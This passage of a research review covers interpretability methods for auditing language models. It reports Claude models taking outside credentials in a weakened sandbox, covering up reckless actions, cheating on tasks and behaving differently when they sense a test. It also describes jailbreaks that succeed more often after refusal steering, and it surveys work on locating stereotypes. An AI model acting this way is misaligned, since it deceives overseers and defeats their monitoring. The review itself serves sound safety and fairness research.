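In a more practical test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the descriptions to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, to see whether they helped find a hidden problem. These agents did better than agents using baseline methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This improves on the earlier search for a planted goal, in which the transcoder had been trained on text describing the goal's fictional background. The researchers also released their code and trained autoencoders for open models, so outsiders can test the method.

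Another Anthropic method, the Jacobian lens, looks for concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) use it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures an activation's causal effect on later output, averaged over many contexts. For example, if activity along some direction tends to make the model write "test" later on, the lens can pick out that concept even in a conversation where the model never writes the word. This makes the lens useful in searching for awareness that a model doesn't express, although averaging could hide effects that occur only in rare situations.

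The paper compares these representations to a global workspace, a theory from neuroscience in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. If the comparison holds, the lens should miss a model's more automatic processing, which could also affect safety. At Anthropic's invitation, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so they were to some extent contributors as well as reviewers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a more independent check of the tool but doesn't test the findings about Claude.

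### More awareness in later models

Anthropic continued these analyses in later system cards and again concluded that Mythos 5, from June 2026, represented its reckless actions as transgressive while taking them. It also concluded again that the model had significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. By November, Anthropic's newest models were Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards.

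For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the scores across models. These scores can't be compared with the 29 per cent figure for Mythos Preview, which included awareness that had no visible effect on the model's choices.

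Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from a separate test. Anthropic put the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computer) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it:

| Model | Audits scoring 6 or more for awareness | Scenarios in which it used outside resources |
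|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement in the sandbox came between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, when awareness in the audits hardly changed, so greater awareness doesn't seem to explain it. But awareness in the audits may not reflect awareness in the sandbox well, and suppressing awareness during the sandbox test would be a more direct check. As cheema points out, the newest card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The judge's link between awareness and a choice is an interpretation of the readouts, not the result of an intervention.

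Outsiders can't fill this gap by repeating the analysis, because the weights are private. Anthropic also chose the published examples, labelled the features and used Claude models for much of the sorting and description. Outsiders can still test behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment in which models were given a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent.

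The experiment used one environment and one added line, which peralice chose from an earlier post as the most "telling" change. The added line could also work as a hint to behave well. Even so, an effect this large in the newer model is a good reason to repeat the suppression experiments and publish the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) already listed among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

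### Effects on training and release

The internal analyses affected the training of Mythos Preview. Anthropic fixed some of the problems its feature monitoring found, though it doesn't say how many. It never used the features as a direct training signal, which was sensible because a model trained to keep a deception feature inactive might learn to deceive without activating it. OpenAI's persona features could also sometimes reveal that a training run was going wrong, but this was in experiments where the researchers had deliberately caused the misalignment.

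The features were less useful for explaining where bad behaviour came from. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had become more common during the later stages of training, and the researchers struggled to trace the increase to particular representations. They sometimes had more success searching the training data for telltale phrases and commands.

The analyses had less influence on release. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because of its skill at cyberattacks, not because of anything it found in the activations. Before allowing wide use inside the company, it spent 24 hours testing an early version, including audits that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated. The testers found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic discovered the most worrying behaviour, including the cover-ups, only later, by monitoring the model's real work. In August,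 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It again cited behaviour, specifically incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and repeated this reason in a September system card.

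## Where do social stereotypes sit in a language model?

A language model can treat people unfairly without hiding a goal or breaking a rule. After the words "The nurse said that", a model may give "she" a much higher probability than "he", although those words don't reveal the nurse's gender. Developers don't intend this, but models pick up the association from ordinary text while learning English, so it could be mixed up with associations they need, such as the one between "woman" and "she".

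### From "nurse" to "she"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, measured this bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2, with a ratio of two probabilities:

y = P(anti-stereotypical pronoun) / P(stereotypical pronoun)

A ratio of 1 means that the two continuations are equally likely, and a ratio below 1 means that the stereotypical one is more likely. In the worked example, "he" has a probability of 3.1 per cent after "The nurse said that" and "she" has 22.4 per cent, so y, the ratio of "he" to "she", is 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the probabilities to 31.5 and 2.4 per cent and raises y to 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change in y, which is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

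To find out how much of that effect passes through a particular neuron or attention head, they borrowed causal mediation analysis from statistics. Suppose a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, and researchers have to separate its contribution from the drug's direct effect. Vig and colleagues treated one component of the network as the mediator and measured two effects:

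Indirect effect: keep the word "nurse", but give the component the activation it has after "man".

Direct effect: change the word to "man", but hold the component at its activation for "nurse".

If a model's y is 0.2 for "nurse" and 10 for "man", the total effect is 10 / 0.2 − 1 = 49. If copying one head's "man" activation into the "nurse" sentence raises y to 0.6, the head's indirect effect is 0.6 / 0.2 − 1 = 2. If the "man" sentence gives 9.6 with the head held at its "nurse" activation, the direct effect is 9.6 / 0.2 − 1 = 47. In this example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Vig and colleagues found that this was roughly true in the models they tested, though it isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network. They also found that a small share of the components accounted for much of the effect, that some components amplified one another, and that larger models showed larger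 effects.

The indirect effect doesn't isolate stereotypes, though. "Man" is male by definition, so a head that carries the information "this person is male" from the noun to the pronoun will have a large indirect effect. The model may need the same head to write "the man said that he". The experiment finds the components that carry gender to the pronoun, whether it comes from a definition or a stereotype.

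### Early layers or late ones?

Later studies disagree about where bias sits. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne et al., 2026) cites earlier work that places biased attention in the middle to late layers, with only a few heads showing it strongly. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu et al., 2025) instead traces bias in GPT-2 medium to MLPs in the lower layers.

The researchers used sentences such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", which a model can complete with a stereotypical word ("soft") or an anti-stereotypical one ("determined"). They measured bias as the gap between the log probabilities of the two versions. They then added noise to the word for the group and restored the original activations one place at a time to see where the gap returned. Over 500 sentences, MLPs at the group word mattered most in about the first six layers for gender and the first eleven for race. In the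 upper layers, the token just before the descriptive word became important.

The method may partly explain this result. Once noise has hidden whether a sentence is about girls or boys, the model needs that information back before it can apply a stereotype. Early layers would therefore score highly even if they only identified the word. Xu and colleagues think these layers memorise which words occur together. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

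Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, found almost the opposite in Llama 3.1 8B, where most bias neurons were in the last two layers. They gave the model prompts such as "___ are always too sensitive about things" and looked for neurons that widened the gap between "Women" and "Men". To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the gap responded at each step. A late neuron that promotes the word "women" would score highly on this prompt even if it had nothing to do with sensitivity.

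D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked in GPT-2 Small for single neurons that respond more to stereotypical words than to other words:

score = ½ [a(stereotypical) / a(anti-stereotypical) + a(stereotypical) / a(unrelated)]

Here a is the neuron's activation. Some scores passed 700,000, which D'Souza takes as a sign of highly specialised "bias neurons". But a ratio can be this large simply because its denominator is close to zero, as when an activation of 0.7 is divided by one of 0.000001. Ablating the top neurons one at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotypical word by 0.03 per cent or less on average. D'Souza gives the largest reduction as 0.71 per cent in one place and 2.38 per cent in another. Between 41 and 51 per cent of the ablations made the stereotype more likely.

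| Study | Model | What the researchers looked for | Where they found most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | Activations that bring a preference back after noise | Lower MLPs at the group word, upper layers just before the descriptive word |
| D'Souza | GPT-2 Small | Neurons more active on stereotypical words | All layers, with peaks in the first for attention and the fifth for MLPs |
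| Gamboa and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons that favour one group word over another | Last two layers |
| Pearman and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Heads that attend more to one answer option | A few clusters, mostly in the middle layers |

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) applied the same method and prompts to Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B. In the middle layers, the circuits relied mainly on attention in Llama and on connections between MLPs in Olmo. The results also depend on the data. With the same method and model, Gamboa and colleagues found that neurons for disability bias were much more concentrated in early layers than neurons for other biases.

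The methods probably matter most, because they detect different steps. To complete the nurse sentence, a model has to identify the noun, retrieve an association, move it to the last token and make a pronoun more likely. Adding noise to the noun and then restoring it is more likely to detect the first step, while scoring neurons by their effect on the answer is more likely to detect the last. Studies that find the same stereotype in early layers and in late layers could therefore both be right. Running all the methods on the same model and sentences would test this.

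### Reading a stereotype without finding its cause

D'Souza also trained probes to distinguish stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones using the output of attention heads. They were about 73 per cent accurate in GPT-2 Small and 80 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the most useful neurons, about 5 per cent of the total, from a probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance.

Zeroing the highest-ranked neurons barely changed the models' scores on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotypical sentence to its opposite. The ideal score is 50 per cent. Llama's score fell from 58.2 to 57.7 per cent, and GPT-2's fell from 55.97 to 55.85 per cent.

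D'Souza suggests that many other components carry the same information, so the stereotype survives. That would fit with the backup components researchers have found in other circuits. A simpler possibility is that the model never used the information the probe detected. In GPT-2, a probe on the token embeddings alone, before any layer had run, was also 73 per cent accurate. The sentences in one StereoSet pair differ only in whether they call a group "dirty" or "clean", so a probe could do fairly well by learning which words tend to be insults, and the neurons that identify an insult needn't be the ones that make the model predict one.

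### Factual gender and stereotypical gender

The pronoun experiments leave open how much the circuits for gender stereotypes overlap with those for the meaning of gendered nouns. Veloso and Schütze tested this with prompts including "The sister is nice, isn't", where "she" follows from the meaning of the noun, and "The nurse is nice, isn't", where it follows only from a stereotype. For each kind of prompt, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour, then tried it on the other kinds.

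In Llama, the circuit for "The nurse identifies as [female]" worked perfectly on "She identifies as [female]". Circuits for factual gender also preserved most of the model's behaviour on stereotypical prompts. Some overlap is expected because all the prompts end in a gendered word, which the model must somehow produce. Still, the overlap leaves little reason to expect a separate stereotype circuit that researchers could remove.

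They then zeroed the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotypical predictions in Llama. The table shows which word the model preferred before and after:

| Preferred word | Stereotypical prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 78.8% → 52.5% | 100% → 89.6% |
| Opposite gender | 21.3% → 17.5% | 0% → 5.5% |
| Neutral, such as "they" | 0% → 30% | 0% → 5% |

The ablation appeared to work on stereotypical prompts, but after it the model got about one in ten factual prompts wrong or avoided gender. About half of those answers were neutral words, which are often acceptable, so the rate of clear errors was closer to one in twenty.

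A shared signal can produce this pattern. Suppose it raises the score of "she" over "he" by 4 after "woman" and by 1 after "nurse". If the model can choose only between those two pronouns, it picks "she" 98 per cent of the time after "woman" and 73 per cent after "nurse". Halving the signal lowers these figures to 88 and 62 per cent. Anyone who tests only the nurse sentence will see a fairer model and miss that it now picks the wrong pronoun after "woman" more often.

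Veloso and Schütze call the two kinds of gender severely entangled. The larger change on stereotypical prompts might mean that some of the neurons are specific to stereotypes, but it could also occur because a weak preference is easier to overturn than a strong one.

### Better scores for the wrong reasons

Damage of a more general kind can also look like fairness. Gamboa and colleagues measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark whose ambiguous questions describe two people without giving enough information to choose between them. The correct answer is "unknown". The bias score is

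s = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotypical answers / answers that name a person) − 1]

A model that guesses at random among the three options is right a third of the time, and half of its wrong answers are stereotypical. Its score is (2/3) × (2 × 1/2 − 1) = 0, the same as a perfectly fair model's.

The researchers set their bias neurons to zero in three models, then tested bias and general knowledge in English, Chinese, German and Filipino:

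| Model | Bias score | Accuracy on knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 → 0.07 | 53% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 → 0.47 | 57% → 53% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 → 0.29 | 41% → 39% |

Llama's bias fell by far the most, but it also lost the most knowledge, so some of its improvement could be guesswork. Olmo's smaller improvement is more convincing because it lost very little knowledge.

Pairs of languages shared 7 to 31 per cent of their top 500 bias neurons. English and Chinese shared the most, and pairs with Filipino shared few. Gamboa and colleagues infer that models encode bias differently in languages with less training text. But their Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexuality, while prompts in the other languages also covered subjects such as religion and age, which may explain part of the difference. Neurons that promote particular words would also differ between languages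 even if the underlying stereotype were the same. The overlap between different kinds of bias was larger, at 11 to 81 per cent.

Xu and colleagues changed weights instead of zeroing neurons. They trained small networks to edit a model so that it gave stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences similar probabilities. In Llama 3 8B, the StereoSet score for gender fell from 72 to 49 per cent. However, the model's score for preferring meaningful sentences to nonsense, such as "Girls tend to be more fish than boys", also fell, from 96 to 82 per cent. Xu and colleagues describe the effect on language ability as little to none, which is hard to accept for a drop of that size.

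Tracing didn't show the best place to edit, either. It pointed to both lower and upper layers, but editing the lower ones damaged the models' language more.

Another result casts doubt on the benchmark itself. When the researchers replaced the descriptive words with synonyms, the gender scores of the four unedited models fell from 66–72 per cent to 45–53 per cent. Most of the measured bias disappeared without any change to the models. Some of the automatically chosen synonyms may have been odd, but a robust stereotype that girls are "soft" should still show up when the word is changed to "gentle". Part of what researchers have located could therefore be a preference for particular phrases.

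### Thinking step by step

A less invasive remedy is to ask the model to reason before it answers, known as chain of thought. Pearman and colleagues tested this on five models and four benchmarks, again with "unknown" as the correct answer. It raised Llama 3 8B's rate of "unknown" answers on BBQ from 43 to 76 per cent, and Mistral 7B's from 64 to 95. But on SocioEconomicQA, a newer benchmark about social class, it lowered the rate from 85 to 68 per cent for QwQ, a model trained for reasoning.

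The researchers looked for an internal change by measuring how much more each attention head attended to the stereotypical option than to the anti-stereotypical one. In three Qwen models, a few clusters of heads attended much more to whichever option the model chose. Chain of thought made these heads split their attention more evenly between the options, rather than silencing them.

Pearman and colleagues conclude that the mitigation is superficial. But balanced attention isn't obviously a failure, since a fair reader would also consider both options. The researchers didn't ablate the heads, so it's unclear whether the heads cause the biased answer or follow a choice made elsewhere in the model.

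Their probes have a similar problem. The probes could usually predict the model's answer from its activations, with or without chain of thought, and the paper concludes that bias remains encoded. But a model has to represent its answer to give it, so a probe can predict the answer whether or not a stereotype produced it.

The models' chains of thought give better evidence that the fix is shallow. The researchers labelled 257 of them by hand and used classifiers on another 27,308. Openly biased statements appeared only in response to SocioEconomicQA, which the researchers say is the only one of the four benchmarks published after the models' training data ended. In some answers to BBQ, the models also repeated details that appear only in another version of the question. The models may have learned that "unknown" is the right answer to questions that look like BBQ.

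### Choosing whom to interview

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on hiring decisions rather than sentence completion. The models chose which job applicants to interview, using applications that differed in signs of race and gender. In a simple version of the task, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a demand to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed between groups by as much as 12 percentage points, despite such instructions. The models' chains of thought showed no sign of this bias.

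The bias favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. A stereotype benchmark could easily fail to detect this, or even give the model a better score for it, because anti-stereotypical preferences offset stereotypical ones in an average. Pushing such a model further away from stereotypes could make its hiring decisions less fair.

Karvonen and Marks instead removed information about the applicant's group. In open models, they found directions for race and gender from a simple artificial dataset, then fixed how far activations extended along them:

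h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂ + m r̂

The first two terms are ordinary ablation, and m is a middle value between the groups. If activations extend 3 units along the direction for one group and 1 for the other, the intervention sets both to 2. This should disturb the model less than setting them to zero, a value neither group normally has. The intervention works the same way whichever group the model favours.

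The remaining differences were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, and the models kept most of their general ability. This is much stronger evidence that the intervention is useful than a better StereoSet score would be, because the researchers tested the decision that matters and found the directions using different data. The result is consistent with the entanglement that Veloso and Schütze found, since a model can evaluate an application without using information about the applicant's gender but may need the same direction to write a biography or translate a sentence into French.

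### Something learned and something added

Language models can learn stereotypes without chat training. GPT-2 had them after pretraining alone, and some of the components involved also handle the ordinary use of gendered words. Developers add refusal later, during chat training, apparently by building on concepts of harm that the model already has.

That makes stereotypes harder to remove without side effects, but not necessarily harder to control. Race and gender directions strongly affected hiring decisions, just as a refusal direction strongly affects refusal. The main difference is that more of a model's ordinary work depends on the gender direction, since many sentences require it to keep track of who is a man and who is a woman, while few ordinary tasks require it to refuse.

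Chat models also learn to reply that a question about two strangers doesn't contain enough information, which resembles a refusal. If Pearman and colleagues are right about BBQ, this reply can hide a stereotype on familiar questions without changing it. It helps little in hiring, where the model has to accept or reject each applicant.

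## How can an internal explanation of a safety behaviour be wrong?

A model can pass a bias test by learning that "unknown" is the right answer to questions in a familiar format. Prompt format can also mislead researchers who look inside a model. They may conclude that a direction represents harm when it tracks the format of their prompts. They can also make mistakes later, when they name a feature, intervene on it, count the results or rule out other explanations.

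### Prompts that differ in more than harm

Researchers compare harmful prompts with harmless ones to find a refusal direction or train a probe. If the harmful prompts are all commands and the harmless ones are mostly questions, the comparison also captures the difference between a command and a question.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models to separate a set of malicious prompts from a set of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on unseen prompts from the same two sets, but much less accurate on other sets. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B flagged only 0.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, but 5.4 per cent of the harmless instructions in another collection.

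To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe for Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 79 per cent of the cleaned prompts from one benchmark. After GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, it flagged only 4 per cent. The probe could have been responding to odd phrases such as "make a bread" or to the form of the instruction, neither of which makes a prompt harmful. Rewording would have changed both, so the test doesn't show exactly which cue mattered.

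A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100 per cent on the original task, so a high score there did not require a representation of harm. When Wang and colleagues asked the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5 per cent of the time on every set, including those on which the probes had failed. The failure is therefore better evidence about the probes and their training data than about what the models represent.

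More varied training data helps only partly. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they didn't. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could score well by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6 per cent of the time. Still, an AUC of 0.912 is far above chance, so the probes had also learned something that transferred to new datasets.

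In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's request, telling the model to classify it, and read the activations there. This raised the probe's AUC on unseen datasets by up to about 4 points. In Llama and Gemma, asking the model to sort requests into classes called "A" and "B" helped about as much as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin, who work for a security company, don't claim that the improved probe reads harmfulness.

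Two easy checks are to hold out whole datasets and to try a word-counting classifier. A stronger check is to vary harm and wording separately, as Zhao and colleagues partly did with XSTest.

### Labels that are too narrow

The name people give a feature depends on which texts they read when naming it. For example, Anthropic studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a question in which the user had spelled out the word "bomb". The researchers concluded that no feature specific to *making* a bomb drove the refusal. But in the examples they published alongside the graph, some of the features seemed to respond specifically to bomb-making.

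The published examples came from an open dataset that was too narrow. The researchers had chosen their own labels using different internal data, and they now wrote more varied prompts to check one of the "bomb" features:

| Prompt | Activity, compared with the highest in the published examples |
|---|---|
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5% |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6% |
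| Code that defines a class called "Bomb" | 90.2% |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3% |

The feature responds to bombs in general, including harmless uses of the word. Anyone relying on the published examples would have drawn the opposite conclusion about why Haiku refused.

Researchers can test a feature's label by writing some prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and others that shouldn't. They can also search automatically for unfamiliar text that activates it strongly. A feature may activate on text that doesn't fit its label, or stay inactive where the label suggests it should be active. Most of the "deception" features, for example, stayed inactive when models lied in the game Secret Hitler.

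### Interventions that do too much or too little

Many steering experiments push activations well outside their normal range. This can break the model, or produce an effect that the direction never has in ordinary use. Researchers can guard against both by testing random directions of the same length and by reporting the effects at strengths that occur without steering.

Ablation more often misleads in the other direction, making a component look less important than it is, because backup components can take over when researchers remove it. The result can also depend on what replaces the missing activity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activity with values from other prompts. Setting a neuron to zero isn't neutral if its activity is rarely zero. It helps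 to use more than one kind of replacement and to include a positive control, such as Kwon's check that the ablations had any effect.

### Patches that create their own effect

Patching along a direction can seem to reveal a mechanism that the model doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with a tiny network. It copies its input x into its first and third neurons, leaves the second at zero, and computes

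y = 2h₂ + h₃

For an input of 1, the neurons' activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. The information travels through h₃, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ never changes.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in both h₁ and h₂ from the run on 5. The neurons become (5, 0, 1) and the output correctly stays at 1. But if the researcher patches only along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, the patch adds 2 to each, so the neurons become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This exactly matches the output of the run on 5, but the patch produces it by using the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

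The same thing happened in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The researchers trained a direction inside an MLP that earlier work had found to be unimportant. Patching along it closed 47 per cent of the gap between the two names' scores, whereas patching the whole MLP slightly widened the gap. When they removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect later layers, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check. They even found misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

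Researchers dispute whether this is an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who would treat well-supported cases as evidence of hidden causal structure. The structure is real in the sense that h₂ can change the output. But a route that is active only under patching doesn't explain why a model refuses when it isn't patched.

Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If a direction divides an activation into two perpendicular parts, then for small changes

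effect of the whole ≈ effect of the part + effect of the rest

In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, patching a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. The rest of the activation must therefore have moved the answer back by about twice the effect of the whole patch (3 − 2 = 1). Training the direction to match the effect of the whole patch, instead of to maximise its own effect, removed most of the excess.

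A larger effect is therefore not better evidence by itself, and this also applies to the refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised for effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied patching in base models, so their figures don't apply directly to steering or ablation in chat models. Their results still raise the worrying possibility that an edit trained to remove a bad behaviour could suppress it through an unusual mechanism and leave intact the one the model normally uses.

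### Counting refusals

Researchers often count refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Suppose they ablate a direction and find no such phrase in 100 replies to harmful requests. If 90 of the replies are gibberish, at most 10 comply with the request, and fewer do if some of those 10 only give a warning.

Gibberish can also make a model look safer. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) scored replies using both refusal phrases and a classifier for harmful content. One steering vector raised Qwen2.5 7B's safety score on harmful requests from 0.88 to 0.93. It also cut the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33 and raised its perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text was, from about 4 to 16. Part of the apparent gain in safety could therefore come from worse writing.

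In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having a language model sort replies into safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible. The model will misclassify some replies, so researchers should also read a sample themselves.

### Side effects that appear under attack

An intervention can change the intended behaviour, preserve general ability and still weaken safety. Goyal and Daumé tested five ways of steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests, and set them up to preserve refusals of harmful ones. The table gives results for the difference of means, with safety on a scale from 0 to 1:

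| Model | Harmless but suspicious requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on the same requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Without the last column, steering would look like a good fix for over-refusal in most of these models.

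A threshold explains how this could happen. Suppose a model refuses any request that extends more than 5 units along the refusal direction. A plain harmful request extends 9 units, while a jailbroken one and a harmless question about a prop knife both extend 6. Subtracting 2 units from each leaves the plain harmful request at 7, so the model still refuses it. But the other two both drop to 4, so the model answers the jailbroken request as well as the question about the knife. Goyal and Daumé found some support for this in Qwen, where a two-dimensional plot of the activations placed jailbroken requests close to harmless ones.

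Goyal and Daumé saw a similar trade-off when they steered models to rely more on a supplied text. The models used relevant text better, but irrelevant text misled them more often. Adding jailbreaks to the data used to tune the steering might help, though Goyal and Daumé doubt it would protect against new attacks.

Steering a model towards a trait unrelated to refusal can still affect refusal. Li and colleagues steered six models towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and "self-awareness". Depending on the trait, simple jailbreaks succeeded up to 57 percentage points more often or up to 50 points less often. A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. For example, steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights made Qwen models refuse more requests, including harmless ones.

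Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. For the jailbreak where the pattern was clearest, it explained at least 85 per cent of the variation between traits in five of the six models. But when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each steering vector, the average effect on jailbreaks shrank by only about 15 to 25 per cent in those models. The overlap therefore predicts the effect well but causes only part of it. The rest could come from other refusal directions, or later layers could restore the removed part.

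### Losing to a simpler method

An internal method may work and still be worse than a simpler one. When Fomin tested the detection of malicious prompts in unseen datasets, the AUC was 0.838 with SAE features and 0.912 with ordinary activations. The SAE read an earlier layer, but ordinary activations from that layer did about as well as those in the main comparison, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. Fomin also cites a 2025 comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues in which SAE probes did worse in 98 per cent of settings across 113 tasks.

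Google DeepMind published its own negative results for SAEs in 2025. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, compared ways of steering models towards particular concepts. SAEs did worse than vectors computed directly from activations, and prompting did better than both.

Newer results haven't overturned the finding that probes are better than SAEs at detection. In 2026, Moustafa and colleagues found that SAE features didn't consistently improve lie detectors. But SAEs can still be useful for discovery because, unlike probes, they can help researchers find things they weren't looking for. Fomin used an SAE to see what the classifiers had learned, and found that 28 to 44 per cent of the most influential features were useful only because of particular training datasets. OpenAI's persona features are another example. Researchers still have to test such discoveries by other means.

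### More than one explanation can fit

Suppose two neurons are both active on every harmful request, and a model refuses if either is active. A circuit that contains either neuron alone reproduces every refusal, so a perfect match doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) confirmed this in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and one circuit could have several valid interpretations.

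Studies of larger models disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits with different parts could be interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. In that case, researchers who found only one of several circuits could still be right about what it does. But in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the circuits weren't interchangeable, and the evidence for them didn't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. Studies that locate the same stereotype in different layers may have a similar problem.

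*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* offers a partial reconciliation. It tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This makes sense because many small changes can change a close decision. If the same is true of refusal, circuits will be least reliable for borderline requests, which include most cases of over-refusal.

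An explanation can even look convincing when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. Probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A probe may legitimately work on a random network, because such a network can preserve a lot of information about its input, but its success there shows that the result needn't have anything to do with training. The paper recommends testing each explanation against specific alternatives, and running the same analysis on a random network is one way to do that.

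### Small models

Many of these findings come from open models that are very small by current standards. Goyal and Daumé tested no model with more than 8 billion weights. Results from small models can be misleading about larger ones. Li and colleagues found that overlap with the refusal direction explained 88 per cent of the variation between traits in Qwen2.5 32B, but only 2 per cent in Qwen2.5 3B. If they had tested only the 3B model, they would have concluded that the refusal direction had nothing to do with this variation.

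Other problems persist in larger models. Wang and colleagues' probes transferred as badly in models with 70 and 72 billion weights as in one with 4 billion. Experiments on small open models can also be repeated by anyone. A result that holds across several model families and doesn't fade with size is probably a better guide to the largest models than one striking example from a private model.

### A checklist for readers

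A reader can check most of these points in a paper's methods section and appendices:

- **Prompts:** Do the harmful and harmless prompts match in topic, wording and format? Did the researchers test on a dataset they hadn't used for training?
- **Labels:** Did anyone try to prove the feature's name wrong with new prompts?
- **Interventions:** Does a random change of the same size have less effect? If ablation did nothing, did the researchers rule out backups and faulty code?
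- **Learned directions:** Is the effect larger than that of patching the whole activation?
- **Measures:** How many of the "compliant" replies are readable and actually harmful?
- **Side effects:** What happened to over-refusal, general ability and resistance to jailbreaks?
- **Baselines:** Would counting words, training a simple probe or just asking the model work as well?
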